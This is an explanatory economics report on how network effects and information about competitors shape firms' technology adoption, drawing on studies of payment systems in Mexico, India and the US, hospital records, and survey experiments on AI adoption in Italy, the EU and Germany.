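Ling Cen, who co-wrote the study of US customers and suppliers, argues that governments could subsidise AI at downstream firms and let it spread from there, according to CUHK Business School. If a subsidised supermarket teaches the bakery that supplies it to use AI, the subsidy creates a second adopter. But if the supermarket switches to a bakery that already uses AI, the number of adopters doesn't rise any further unless the old bakery or its rivals adopt AI to win back customers.

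## How strong is the pull when a technology works only if partners use it too?

Payment technologies such as shops' card terminals have a clear network effect, so they show how strongly firms depend on each other's adoption. Studies of them also measure actual use, such as the number of shops with terminals, rather than job adverts or website text.

### Debit cards and corner shops in Mexico

Between 2009 and 2012, the Mexican government issued debit cards to about a million poor households that already received cash benefits. It wanted to save them trips to the bank, and officials expected few to use the cards in shops. *Financial Technology Adoption* (Higgins, 2022) uses the programme to study how shops respond when their customers get cards. The programme didn't change what a card terminal cost a shop, so it affected shops only indirectly, through their customers.

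The cards reached 259 towns and cities at different times, which let Higgins compare places that had them with places that didn't have them yet. Of 40 local characteristics and trends that might have predicted the timing, only two did, about as many as chance would produce. In the median place, the share of households with a card jumped from 36% to 54% in a week.

A jump of this size can change a shop's decision. One large bank charged $27 a month for a terminal unless the shop took at least $2,000 a month in card payments, which about 95% of corner shops would not have done. Suppose a shop has 60 regular customers, and accepting cards would add $1 a month to its profits, before the fee, for each customer who has one. The terminal would bring in about $22 a month if 36% of customers had cards and about $32 if 54% did, so the shop would gain from having it only in the second case.

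The number of corner shops with terminals rose by 3% within two months and was 18% higher after two years. About 26% of corner shops in Mexican cities had terminals before the programme, so the 18% rise is roughly five percentage points. Supermarkets did not respond, because nearly all of them already took cards.

The new terminals then seem to have led other consumers to get debit cards. The number of cards from other banks was 19% higher after nearly six months and 28% higher after two years. The six-month increase was 33% where corner shops had installed terminals quickly and almost zero where they had been slower. A network effect would produce this order of events. Word of mouth could also spread cards, but the increase was no larger where people had closer social ties.

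The richest fifth of consumers moved about 13% of their supermarket spending to corner shops. Corner shops' sales rose by 6% and their profits by 19%, according to Innovations for Poverty Action. With the network effect, corner shops also took business from supermarkets, which lost about as much in sales as the corner shops gained.

Higgins also surveyed 1,760 owners of corner shops in places the programme had not reached. Only 11% to 16% expected a terminal to raise their profits by more than the programme had raised profits elsewhere. Higgins takes this as evidence that shops and customers were waiting for each other to adopt. Owners may be right that adopting alone would bring little, but they also seemed to underestimate how many new customers a terminal would attract.

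### Withdrawn banknotes in India

On the evening of 8 November 2016, the Indian government announced that 500- and 1,000-rupee notes would stop being legal tender at midnight. These notes made up 86.4% of the value of cash in circulation. People could deposit them, but banks ran short of new notes until January, and cash supplies returned to normal only in February. People could still use the money in their bank accounts, so many shops began to accept payments by phone.

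Crouzet, Gupta and Mezzanotti (2023), in *Shocks and Technology Adoption*, analysed shops' transactions on the country's largest mobile wallet. Shops could join for free with only a phone and a bank account. The number of transactions grew by more than 150% in the first week, and use did not fall back when cash returned.

Higgins points out that this shock, unlike the Mexican programme, hit both sides of the market at once. Shops lost cash sales just as their customers lost cash, so the study can't isolate how shops respond to customers. But it can test whether adoption, once begun, led to further adoption.

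Crouzet and colleagues compared districts to separate the effect of the cash shortage from other national changes. Cash was scarcer where chest banks, which distribute the central bank's new notes, held a smaller share of local deposits. In districts one standard deviation more exposed to the shortage, the number of shops using the wallet grew 20% more and the value of payments grew 55% more. The more exposed districts were more rural and held fewer deposits, but Crouzet and colleagues adjusted for these differences, and wallet use had followed similar trends before the shock. Households in the more exposed districts also cut their spending more, which rules out a local boom as the explanation.

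Two other patterns suggest a network effect. In the exposed districts, new shops kept joining at a higher rate throughout the spring of 2017, after cash had returned. A one-off switching cost could explain why existing users stayed, but not why new ones kept joining. Adoption also grew more where more users were nearby at the outset. The rise in payments was 19% smaller for every 50 km between a district and the nearest city where the wallet was already popular. Distance from these cities did not predict the use of mobile phones or online loans, so a general taste for technology is a less likely explanation.

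Crouzet and colleagues then estimated the size of the network effect with a model. If a shop normally earns 1 by taking cash, it earns the following with the wallet:

0.974 + 0.062X

A shop that uses the wallet earns 2.6% less than with cash if no other shop uses it and 3.6% more if all do, so it breaks even when 42% do (0.026/0.062). They estimate that the shortage temporarily cut profits from cash by 21.5%. A cut of 14.2% would have been enough to start adoption in a district with no users. A temporary shock can therefore have a lasting effect, as in the earlier model with two stable outcomes.

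By the end of May 2017, adoption had risen by about 6.5 percentage points. In the model, the rise would have been about three points, or roughly 45%, smaller without the network effect. This estimate depends on how fast cash regained its appeal. If that took three times as long as Crouzet and colleagues assume, the network effect explains only about 25% of the rise.

Even if every shop adopts the wallet, the network benefit is worth only 6.2% of a shop's profits. It could still have a large effect on adoption because the wallet was free, so many shops were close to indifferent between it and cash. The same benefit would matter much less for a technology that cost a fifth of a shop's profits.

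Shops that had used the wallet before the shock had little left to learn about it, yet their transactions still doubled by May, so learning from other shops probably doesn't explain all of the growth. In an online survey of about 430 people who adopted electronic payments at the time, 75% said that growing use on the other side of the market was an important reason, while 44% had learned about them from friends and family. The respondents may not be typical of Indian shopkeepers and consumers.

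In the model, longer, milder interventions also work better than short, severe ones. A cash shortage half as deep that faded half as fast would have raised adoption after three years by 7.8 points instead of 6.4, with the same total loss of cash. Crouzet and colleagues say in their introduction that it would also have made adoption more even across districts. But in their results the standard deviation across districts is higher, at 19.9 points instead of 18.6, although it is lower relative to average adoption.

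*Demographics and Technology Diffusion*, a later study by Crouzet, Ghosh and colleagues, isolates the effect of customers on shops' adoption of phone payments in India. Younger adults are far more likely to pay by phone. Using past birth rates as an instrument for the age of a district's population, the study finds that younger customers lead more shops to adopt.

### Electronic payments between American banks

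Banks face a similar problem with the automated clearinghouse (ACH), an American system for small recurring payments such as wages and mortgage instalments, because a payment can go through only if both banks use it. *Network Externalities and Technology Adoption* (Gowrisankaran and Stavins, 2002) followed about 11,000 banks from 1995 to 1997 and counted a bank as an adopter in any quarter when it sent at least one ACH payment.

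They estimated how banks respond to others nearby in three ways, which the table compares for a rise of ten percentage points in other banks' adoption:

| What changes other banks' adoption | Rise in a bank's own chance of adopting |
|---|---|
| Anything, after adjusting for permanent differences and national trends | 4.7 points |
| Their size and the concentration of the local market | About 9 points |
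| Decisions by the distant head offices of large banks | 4.4 points |

The first figure is a correlation. A regional advertising campaign for electronic payments could produce it without any influence between banks.

The second method uses bank size as an instrument for adoption. A large bank can spread the fixed costs of ACH over more customers, so it is more likely to adopt, and its size should not otherwise affect whether a small bank nearby adopts. But large banks may also choose areas where employers are keen to pay wages electronically. The estimates are also suspiciously high. Gowrisankaran and Stavins found reaction slopes of 0.86 to 0.93, which would imply social multipliers of 7 to 14.

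The third method is the most convincing. A bank with many branches adopts ACH for all of them or none. If a small-town bank's only neighbours are minor branches of large banks, the large banks will hardly consider it when they decide whether to adopt. Gowrisankaran and Stavins measured how local banks responded to adoption by neighbouring branches that each held less than 5% of their parent bank's deposits. The estimate is 4.4 points, with a standard error of 1.4, from only 237 observations in isolated rural areas. The method also assumes that large banks with ACH didn't favour towns that were about to adopt it anyway.

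Gowrisankaran and Stavins used this estimate to simulate small groups of banks. With two banks in an area, each adopts 44% of the time in the best stable outcome and 30% in the worst. If the two banks decided jointly, each would adopt about 67% of the time, because they would consider how each one's adoption benefits the other.

Other banks' adoption mattered more than the volume of payments they sent, which suggests that the benefit came from being able to exchange payments with more banks. However, Ackerberg and Gowrisankaran later concluded in *Quantifying Equilibrium Network Externalities in the ACH Banking Industry* that most of the difficulty lay in the fixed costs customers faced when they started to use ACH, so network effects between banks may not have been the main obstacle.

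### A benchmark for other technologies

The three studies report their results in different units, but a rough calculation makes them comparable. In India, adoption rose by 6.5 points with the network effect and would have risen by about 3.5 without it. In Mexico, the government's cards raised the share of households with a card by 18 points, and Higgins puts the total rise after a year at 27 points. For American banks, the multiplier follows from the estimated slope:

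| | Total rise for each point of direct rise | Implied reaction slope |
|---|---|---|
| Shops in India | 1.9 | 0.46 |
| Households in Mexico | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| Small-town banks in the US | 1.8 | 0.44 |

These figures are approximate. The Indian figure comes from a model, and it would grow over time because adoption would have declined without the network effect. The Mexican figure assumes that each extra card went to a household that had none, but some people may have taken out a second card. The American figure relies on a formula that applies to large groups, but these banks had few neighbours.

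Even so, more than half of the rise in each case would have happened without feedback, although these technologies are of little use without partners. If a study found a higher slope for a tool that works without partners, such as a chatbot, a likely explanation would be sorting or a correlated shock.

Some places could tip even when the average slope is below 1. In India, the response came mostly from the two fifths of districts most exposed to the cash shortage, while less exposed districts barely differed from each other. Tipping would produce this pattern if only a severe shortage could push a district past its threshold.

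### Hospital records and competing systems

Electronic medical records have more in common with business AI than payments do. They are useful to a hospital that adopts alone, and hospitals must choose between vendors whose systems may not work together. Lin (2023), in *Strategic Complements or Substitutes?*, used instrumental variables to account for unrecorded features of local markets and found that adoption by some US hospitals made others more likely to adopt. Lin also estimated that a hospital earned 9.2% more from adopting records if it chose the dominant local vendor instead of a marginal one.

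The choice of vendor matters because adoption alone doesn't connect hospitals. If ten hospitals all buy the same system, all 45 pairs of hospitals can exchange records. If five buy one system and five buy an incompatible one, only 20 pairs can, even though all ten hospitals have adopted. Lin finds that a subsidy for coordinated adoption would connect hospitals more effectively than a subsidy for adoption alone, especially before most hospitals have chosen a system.

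Hospitals that belong to a chain may have to choose between matching their neighbours and the rest of the chain. A companion article, *To follow the market or the parent system* (Lin, 2023), found that these hospitals tended to choose the vendor their chain preferred, although experienced adopters were also open to vendors popular with other hospitals. A local peer effect could therefore look weak because a hospital is following distant hospitals in its chain.

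Widespread adoption has not solved the compatibility problem. Dix, Moran and Nguyen (2026) report that hospitals' systems still share little data, particularly when they come from different vendors, and that 64% of physicians lack data from outside providers.

### Which uses of AI need partners?

The payment studies are a poor guide to how firms adopt chatbots, which a firm can use even if its partners don't. They are more relevant to AI agents that negotiate, order and pay on a firm's behalf, if those agents can deal only with other agents.

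Suppose a food wholesaler buys from 50 suppliers. An ordering agent costs €4,000 a month and saves €200 a month for each supplier with a compatible system, so the wholesaler won't adopt it until at least 20 suppliers have one. If the suppliers are also waiting for their customers to adopt, adoption may never start.

AI could also weaken this dependence, because a language model can read an ordinary email or a scanned price list. Suppose the wholesaler's agent can deal by email with suppliers that lack a compatible system, and saves €100 a month on each. The agent then saves €5,000 a month even if no supplier has a compatible system, so the wholesaler adopts it straight away. Each supplier that installs a compatible system adds €100 to the monthly savings instead of €200. In the threshold model, the private gain g rises and the network benefit β halves.

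Firms still need some coordination with their partners even when an agent can read emails. The wholesaler may want proof that a supplier's agent is authorized to agree a price, and both firms need a record they can use to settle disputes. Automatic payment requires a system that both firms accept. Firms may adopt agents for simple orders without waiting for their partners, but wait much longer to use them for binding contracts.

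As with hospital records, adoption could be high even if firms' systems are incompatible. If a large supermarket requires one format and its main rival another, a small supplier must pay for both or give up a customer. A survey that records only whether firms use AI agents would not detect this incompatibility.

The supplier and customer studies of AI don't show how much compatibility matters, because most of them count AI staff, patents or words in company reports rather than connections between firms' systems.

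Researchers could adapt the method that Gowrisankaran and Stavins used for small-town banks. Suppose a multinational food producer decides to accept orders from AI agents in every country where it sells. A small wholesaler in Portugal has no influence on that decision. If wholesalers that already bought a lot from the producer then adopt ordering agents sooner than similar wholesalers that bought little, the difference would measure their response to a partner's adoption. To separate the pull of compatibility from the effect of learning about AI from a partner, researchers could check whether the wholesalers choose agents that work with the producer's system, and whether they also adopt AI tools unrelated to ordering.

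## What do firms do when they learn how many competitors use AI?

Firms can respond to their competitors' use of AI only if they know about it. An accountancy firm, for example, rarely sees which software its rivals use, and those rivals may hide their AI to protect an advantage or advertise it to impress clients. Because firms lack this information, researchers have been able to test for peer effects with experiments that correct what randomly chosen firms believe about their competitors' use of AI.

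### The shared design

Suppose many bakeries guess that 10% of similar bakeries use AI, when the true share is 30%. A survey tells a random half of them the true figure. The informed bakeries then expect 26% of their competitors to use AI in two years, while the others expect 18%. Of the informed bakeries, 44% plan to use AI, compared with 40% of the others. An eight-point rise in expected adoption has therefore raised planned adoption by four points, so the reaction slope is 4/8, or 0.5.

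Because chance decides which bakeries get the information, neither sorting nor correlated shocks can explain the difference, apart from bad luck in the draw.

Cullen and colleagues ran such an experiment in Italy, and Baumann and colleagues ran one in twelve EU countries. Menkhoff (2025), in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, also checked what German firms had done a year later. The three experiments differ in what they told firms and what they measured:

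| | Italy | Twelve EU countries | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | February to May 2025 | November and December 2025 | June 2024 |
| Information | Share of similar firms with AI or robots | Share of similar firms investing in AI, at home and in the three largest EU economies | Share of firms in the industry using AI, or studies of AI's effect on productivity |
| Main outcome | Plans to use AI or robots by 2027 | Share of next year's investment planned for AI | Beliefs, prices and later adoption |

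### Italian firms planned more robots

Cullen and colleagues added questions to the Bank of Italy's annual survey, and about 3,080 firms answered them. Each firm guessed what share of firms of similar size in its sector used AI, robots or both. The researchers then showed half of the firms an estimate of that share calculated from the previous year's survey. The estimates ranged from 13% for larger hotels and restaurants to 61% for larger firms in miscellaneous manufacturing.

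Most firms had guessed far too low. In the uninformed group, the average guess was 24.6 percentage points below the figure, and 93% of firms were at least 2.5 points too low. Part of this gap may be due to definitions, since the figure included firms that were only experimenting or planned to start by the end of 2024, while a manager might think only of serious users. The uninformed firms also expected 19% of their competitors to use AI or robots by 2027, although about half planned to use AI themselves.

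The information raised expectations of competitors' adoption, but only plans for robots clearly rose with them. Predictive AI here means systems that forecast or classify, as opposed to generative AI:

| | Uninformed firms | Informed firms | Difference | Reaction slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share of competitors with AI or robots by 2027 | 19.3% | 27.4% | 8.1 points | – |
| Firms planning to use robots | 37.6% | 44.3% | 6.7 points | 0.704 |
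| Firms planning to use predictive AI | 48.1% | 50.2% | 2.1 points | 0.020 |
| Firms planning to use generative AI | 52.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points | 0.066 |

For every ten points by which a firm had underestimated its competitors' adoption, the information raised its expectation of their future adoption by 3.4 points and its chance of planning to use robots by 2.4 points. That is a rise of about 0.7 points in the chance of planning to use robots for each one-point rise in expected competitor adoption.

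The results for AI are too imprecise to show that firms ignore competitors' AI use, because the 90% confidence intervals include increases of up to 7.4 points for predictive AI and 5.1 points for generative AI. Cullen and colleagues still conclude that AI plans responded clearly less than robot plans did, but the average effects support this only weakly. The effects on robots and predictive AI differ by 4.6 points, with a standard error of about 4.5 if the two estimates are independent. The slopes, which differ by 0.68 with a standard error of about 0.3, support the conclusion better.

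The robot result could also be a chance finding, since the study looked at several outcomes. The team publicly registered the study, as *An Experiment on AI Adoption* (Cullen, 2025), after analysing the first answers, so the registration could not commit them in advance to a main outcome. If the information had no effect on any of the three plans, and the plans were independent, there would be an 8% chance that at least one average effect looked as strong as the one for robots. The slope for robots is harder to attribute to chance, because it is 3.5 standard errors from zero.

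Among uninformed firms in the experiment, those that expected more of their competitors to adopt were more likely to plan to use each of the three technologies. A researcher who had only this correlation might have reported a peer effect for AI that the randomised comparison doesn't confirm.

### Firms that corrected their first guess

About 95% of the Italian firms answered online or in a form that let them return to earlier questions. Some apparently went back and changed their guesses after seeing the true figure. Informed firms' recorded guesses were more accurate than those of uninformed firms, and suspiciously many matched the figure exactly. The 5% of firms that an interviewer visited in person did not show this pattern.

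These corrections don't affect the 6.7-point rise in robot plans, which comes from comparing two randomly assigned groups without using their guesses. But they could distort the slope. A firm that guessed 10%, saw that the true figure was 50% and changed its answer to match would appear to have learned nothing, even though it had learned more than most firms.

Cullen and colleagues therefore replaced every firm's guess with a prediction. Using only uninformed firms, they estimated how guesses varied with sector, size, exports, current technology and other traits, then applied the result to both informed and uninformed firms. The predictions no longer differed between the two groups, but they explained only 28% of the variation in guesses among firms not used to build them.

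The predictions also make it harder to separate firms with wrong beliefs from firms that could use robots. The figures shown to firms were highest in parts of manufacturing, so many of the firms with the largest predicted errors were probably manufacturers. Manufacturers also have more use for robots. In 2025, 46% of metal and engineering firms had them, compared with 5% of transport and communication firms. The information raised robot plans by 11.2 points among firms with larger predicted errors and by 3.4 points among the rest, but this difference could be due to chance. Even if it is real, the first group may have responded more because robots suited its work.

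Dividing the 6.7-point rise in robot plans by the 8.1-point rise in expected adoption gives a slope of 0.83. This cruder estimate is less precise than 0.704, but it doesn't use the guesses, so the corrected answers can't have produced the robot result.

### European firms planned to spend more on AI

Baumann and colleagues asked only about AI. Each firm guessed what share of similar firms had invested in AI by June 2025, both in its own country and in Germany, France and Italy combined. Informed firms then heard the two true figures. Most interviews took place by telephone, which makes it harder to go back and correct an answer, and the informed firms' recorded guesses were almost identical to the other firms'.

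The team registered this experiment in *Innovation Across Borders* (Baumann, 2025) before the interviews began. The registration also included a plan to compare firms with good and poor access to credit, because a firm that learns it is behind may lack the money to catch up. The published comparisons cover size, exports, current AI use and several other traits, but not credit.

Informed firms planned to devote 10.13% of their investment over the next 12 months to AI, compared with 8.33% among uninformed firms. The information also raised firms' estimates of the share of other firms that would invest in AI, from 23.6% to 27.9% for domestic firms and from 28.2% to 31.5% for firms in the three large economies.

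UCLA Anderson Review's *Who Cares When Foreigners Adopt AI?* reports that firms that had overestimated others' adoption generally kept their plans unchanged. But Baumann and colleagues describe a negative effect among firms that had overestimated domestic investment. An information campaign could therefore discourage some firms, for example small Italian construction firms, for which the survey's figure was only 2%.

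### How wrong were the European firms?

Baumann and colleagues' working paper contains conflicting figures for how far firms underestimated their competitors. The non-technical summary in Baumann and colleagues' ECB version gives an average gap of more than twenty percentage points. The introduction gives 14 points for domestic firms and seven for foreign ones. The averages in the paper's own charts imply even less:

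| | Actual share investing in AI | Average guess | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar firms in the same country | 28% | 16% | 12 points |
| Similar firms in Germany, France and Italy | 25% | 21% | 4 points |

The introduction's figures might still be right, because an average over firms can differ from an average over countries. A gap of more than 20 percentage points is much harder to reconcile with the data. Firms guessed 16% on average, so a gap that large would require more than 36% of similar firms to be investing in AI, and only Austria had a rate that high.

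Even Austria's rate is inconsistent, at 48% in the text and 37% in the chart. Greece's is 20% in the text and 18% in the chart. The chart is probably correct, because the figures prepared for Austrian firms in the survey also average 37% when weighted by the number of firms each is based on.

In most of the countries, firms thought AI investment was more common in the three large economies than at home. Austrian firms, for instance, guessed 18% for Austria and 21% for the large economies, when the true figures were 37% and 25%. Baumann and colleagues see almost no relationship between countries' actual rates and their firms' guesses, but their chart does show one, with guesses about four points higher where actual investment is ten points higher.

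Some of the "true" figures were uncertain. The survey divided firms into 96 groups by country, sector and size. The average group had 56 respondents, but the smallest had three. Larger Finnish construction firms, for example, heard that 75% of their peers had invested in AI, a figure based on eight firms. If two of the firms that said yes had said no, it would have been 50%. Such errors exaggerate how wrong individual firms were, but they should largely cancel out in the averages. They also don't invalidate the experiment, because firms responded to the figure they heard, accurate or not.

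### Separating domestic from foreign competitors

Every informed firm heard both figures, so simply comparing informed and uninformed firms can't show which figure mattered. Baumann and colleagues instead used differences in firms' mistakes. A Dutch shop that was right about the Dutch figure but underestimated the foreign one learned mainly about foreign shops. Another shop might have been wrong only about the Dutch figure. The researchers compared each kind of firm with uninformed firms that had made the same mistakes.

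This table shows how the information changed beliefs and plans for every ten points by which a firm had underestimated each group:

| Change among informed firms | Ten points too low about domestic firms | Ten points too low about foreign firms |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of domestic firms investing | 2.59 points | 1.54 points |
| Expected share of foreign firms investing | 0.36 points | 4.34 points |
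| Own investment planned for AI | 1.40 points | −0.09 points |

Let D be the effect on a firm's plans of expecting one percentage point more domestic firms to invest in AI, and F the effect of expecting one point more foreign firms to do so. The two columns then give two equations:

2.59D + 0.36F = 1.40

1.54D + 4.34F = −0.09

Their solution is D = 0.57 and F = −0.22. Given the average changes in beliefs, these values imply a rise of about 1.7 points (4.3 × 0.57 − 3.3 × 0.22) in the share of investment planned for AI. The actual rise was 1.8 points.

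The negative value of F reflects an indirect effect. Firms that learned of more AI investment abroad also expected more of it at home, perhaps because they thought their own country would catch up. Those higher expectations for home should alone have raised their planned AI share by 1.54 × 0.57, or about 0.9 points. Their plans didn't rise, so the estimated effect of the foreign news itself is negative and offsets that increase.

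F could be zero, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.53 to 0.09, but the interval makes a foreign effect as large as the domestic one very unlikely. The null result for AI in Italy is weaker evidence, because the interval for each slope reaches about 0.5.

About a third of the firms were in Germany, France or Italy, so the "foreign" figure they heard included their own country. Leaving these firms out hardly changes the result (D is 0.52 and F is −0.23). Baumann and colleagues chose these three large economies because they expected them to have the most influence, but firms in other foreign countries could still matter. A Portuguese hotel, for example, may pay more attention to Spanish hotels than to German ones.

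The method also assumes that firms with larger errors don't respond more strongly for other reasons. Firms underestimated domestic investment most in countries where it was common, such as Austria and Germany. If firms there find it easier to increase AI spending after any good news about AI, the estimated response to domestic competitors could reflect that advantage instead.

### German firms a year later

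According to its registration, *Firms' AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2024), Menkhoff's experiment was planned as a survey of about 6,000 firms, divided equally into three groups. One group received no information, one read about studies that had found large productivity gains from generative AI, and one learned how many firms in its industry had used AI a year earlier.

That last figure was already out of date. The share of German firms using AI had risen from 13.3% to 27% in a year, according to the ifo Institute's *More Companies in Germany Using Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A firm that guessed 20% might therefore have underestimated the share at the time, even though its guess was higher than the figure it saw.

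Menkhoff found that the information raised beliefs about AI's productivity potential among firms with both high and low initial expectations, but did not make them more certain of those beliefs. A year later, firms that had become more optimistic were more likely to have adopted AI if the person who answered the survey had a lot of authority over decisions. A plausible explanation is that an employee who can't approve purchases may learn about AI without the firm changing anything. But firms whose respondents have more authority may also differ in other ways, such as being small and run by their owners.

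This is the only one of the three experiments with results on later adoption. It needed a comparison group because many firms in every group would have adopted AI during the year without any information. The share of German firms using AI rose from 41% in 2025 to 54.5% in 2026, according to osna.fm's *Artificial Intelligence Adoption Surges in German Business Sector*.

Learning about competitors may not be the only cause of the later adoption, though. Menkhoff links the adoption to beliefs about productivity, which firms could also have formed by reading about the studies.

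Firms that already used AI also cut their prices when they learned how many competitors used it. For example, an architect's office that believed few rivals had AI might have hoped to keep its savings as profit, then lowered its fees after learning that rivals could afford to lower theirs too. The same information made firms that had not yet adopted AI more optimistic about their business.

### Why did AI plans respond in Europe but not in Italy?

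Cullen and colleagues offer two explanations for why learning about competitors had only a weak effect on Italian firms' plans to use AI. Many firms already planned to use it, which left less room for an increase. Firms may also have felt more urgency to match competitors' robots, an established technology, than competitors' experiments with AI. Neither explanation is fully convincing. About half of the Italian firms had no plans to use AI, and the European firms responded to news about AI even though many of them were also only experimenting with it.

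A more likely explanation is that the Italian survey measured whether a firm planned to use AI at all, while the European one measured how much it planned to spend. A firm that already uses a chatbot might decide to buy a forecasting system as well after learning about its competitors. That would raise its planned spending but wouldn't change its answer to a yes-or-no question about using AI.

Baumann and colleagues also report whether firms planned any AI investment. On this yes-or-no measure, the slope for domestic competitors is 0.54, with a standard error of 0.39, so the true slope could easily be zero. The Italian and European results for AI are therefore compatible.

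A comparison in the appendix to Baumann and colleagues' ECB version also suggests that the headline result comes mostly from AI users planning to spend more, not from firms trying AI for the first time. For every ten points by which they had underestimated domestic competitors' AI use, informed firms that already used AI raised its planned share of investment by 1.75 points. Informed firms that didn't use AI raised it by only 0.22 points, which could be due to chance.

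The same ten-point error raised non-users' expectations of domestic AI investment by only 0.3 points, compared with 3.3 points among users. The information apparently didn't change what non-users believed about firms at home, so the experiment can't show whether they would respond to competitors if those beliefs changed.

The Italian information was also less specific. A metalworking firm told that 59% of its competitors used AI or robots might reasonably have thought of robots, which were common in its sector. Experiments with separate figures for each technology would show whether this explains the difference.

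Timing may also matter, since the European survey took place more than six months after the Italian one, while AI use was rising quickly. Something particular to Italian firms is unlikely to be the explanation, because the slope in the European experiment was higher in Germany, France and Italy combined (0.98) than elsewhere.

Another possible explanation for the European result is anchoring, people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have just heard. The interviewer told informed firms that, say, 30% of their peers had invested in AI, and shortly afterwards asked what percentage of their own investment would go to AI. A yes-or-no question is less prone to this bias. However, the firms also heard a foreign figure, and it had no detectable effect on their plans.

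Respondents may also have wanted to seem up to date. Cullen and colleagues doubt that this explains the Italian result, because respondents who wanted to seem up to date should have claimed to want AI as well as robots. Records of later spending would be a better test for both biases.

### Learning or competition?

The stronger response to domestic firms fits both learning and competition. The Italian and European teams tried to separate the two by comparing markets, on the reasoning that competitive pressure should be weaker where a few firms dominate. The results point in opposite directions:

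| Market | Italy: slope for robot plans | Europe: slope for AI spending |
|---|---|---|
| Less concentrated | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| More concentrated | 0.73 | 0.42 |

Cullen and colleagues infer from their result that competition can't be the whole explanation, while Baumann and colleagues see theirs as suggestive evidence that competition is an explanation. But both differences are smaller than their standard errors, which are about 0.4, so the results could differ by chance even if concentration had no effect in either experiment.

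The evidence for the European contrast is especially weak. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that in less concentrated markets, the information changed firms' beliefs too little to estimate the slope reliably. The information's direct effect on plans was almost the same in both kinds of market. For every ten points by which firms had underestimated AI use among domestic competitors, their planned AI share rose by 1.44 points in less concentrated markets and 1.35 points in more concentrated ones.

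The measures of concentration are also crude. The Italian study used 11 sectors, and the European one used four, each divided by country and firm size. A hotel and a software company can both belong to "services" even if they have no customers in common. The European study also calculated concentration from the sales of firms in its survey, so it could miss a market's largest company.

Concentration isn't a simple measure of competitive pressure, either. Just two firms can put very strong pressure on each other, as the parcel carriers do, while one carrier among a hundred may hardly notice what any other does.

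Baumann and colleagues also found a larger slope in sectors that mostly serve local customers (0.68) than in sectors that trade across borders (0.47). They consider this consistent with competition, since firms in local sectors compete mainly with domestic rivals. But most domestic firms in these sectors don't compete with each other, though they could still learn from each other, as a builder in Munich might from one in Hamburg. The finding is therefore at least as consistent with learning, and the difference could again be due to chance.

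The survey's wording may have made competition seem more relevant than it was. The message introduced the figures as information about "potential competitors in your sector and size class". This might have made the Munich builder worry about rivals, even though most of the firms counted in the figure were too far away to take its customers.

The German results suggest that both mechanisms matter. The price cuts by existing AI users fit a fear that rivals will charge less, and are hard to explain by learning about AI alone. The optimism among non-adopters is harder to explain by fear, because a firm that expects to lose customers should become more pessimistic. The non-adopters may have concluded that AI could help them too.

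Researchers could better separate learning from competition by varying which firms they tell respondents about. A hairdresser in Lyon can learn from hairdressers in Marseille but doesn't compete with them. A survey could tell some Lyon hairdressers how many of their local competitors use AI for bookings, and tell others how many hairdressers in Marseille do. If both figures were equally surprising and both groups changed their plans equally, learning would be the likelier explanation. A response only to the Lyon figure would suggest competition, if the hairdressers thought both figures told them equally much about what AI could do for them.

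### Can the slopes go into the multiplier formula?

In the social multiplier, 1/(1 − s), s is the slope relating firms' adoption to other firms' adoption, with both measured in the same units. Baumann and colleagues' slope of 0.570 relates a share of investment to a share of firms, so it can't be used as s.

Suppose that 28 of 100 firms invest in AI and a subsidy persuades another ten to start. If all the firms notice, the estimate of 0.570 implies that they will raise the AI share of their investment by an average of 5.7 points. This will lead to a second round of responses only if some of the other 62 firms start to invest, because the number of investors stays at 38 if the existing ones do all of the extra spending. The estimate doesn't measure how many new firms will start.

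The yes-or-no measure of planned AI investment has the right units for calculating a multiplier, and its slope of 0.54 would imply a multiplier of 2.2. But the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from about −0.2 to 1.3, which allows for anything from slight discouragement to tipping.

The Italian slope of 0.704 is closer to what should go into the formula. If firms carried out their plans, it would imply a multiplier of 1/(1 − 0.704), or 3.4. A subsidy that directly led 100 firms to use robots would eventually produce about 340 users. Because of sampling error, the slope could plausibly be anywhere from 0.31, which implies a multiplier of 1.4, to slightly above 1, where the formula no longer applies.

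A slope of 0.7 is surprisingly high. The payment technologies had slopes of only about 0.33 to 0.46, even though they are useless without partners, while a factory can use a robot whether or not its competitors have one. A likely reason is that the 0.7 slope measures how plans respond to beliefs, and plans may respond to beliefs much more strongly than purchases respond to other firms' purchases. Sorting can't explain the high slope, because the firms that received the information were chosen at random.

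The multiplier would reach 3.4 only if firms also noticed every change in their competitors' adoption. In the European data, firms' guesses were only about four points higher where actual AI investment was ten points higher. If Italian firms notice competitors' use of robots no better than that, a ten-point rise in adoption would raise their estimates of it by four points, and the slope would fall to 0.4 × 0.704, or 0.28.

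The Italian slope also mixes two technologies. It relates plans for robots to the share of competitors with AI or robots. A firm that already uses AI doesn't raise that share when it buys a robot, so its purchase wouldn't set off another round in this calculation. The table shows how such adjustments would change the multiplier. The figures for unfulfilled plans and for firms that already use AI are only illustrative:

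| Assumption | Slope | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| None of these adjustments | 0.70 | 3.4 |
| Firms carry out only half of their extra plans | 0.35 | 1.5 |
| Firms notice only 40% of changes in competitors' adoption | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| 40% of new robot users already use AI | 0.42 | 1.7 |
| All three | 0.08 | 1.1 |

Bilgin and colleagues found evidence in Turkish firms' records that competitors' robots influence actual adoption, but those records don't show how many of the Italian firms will carry out their plans. Cullen and her co-authors registered a plan to survey the Italian firms again about 12 months after the experiment. They also hope to use customs and tax records to see whether informed firms became more likely to buy from companies that sell robots.
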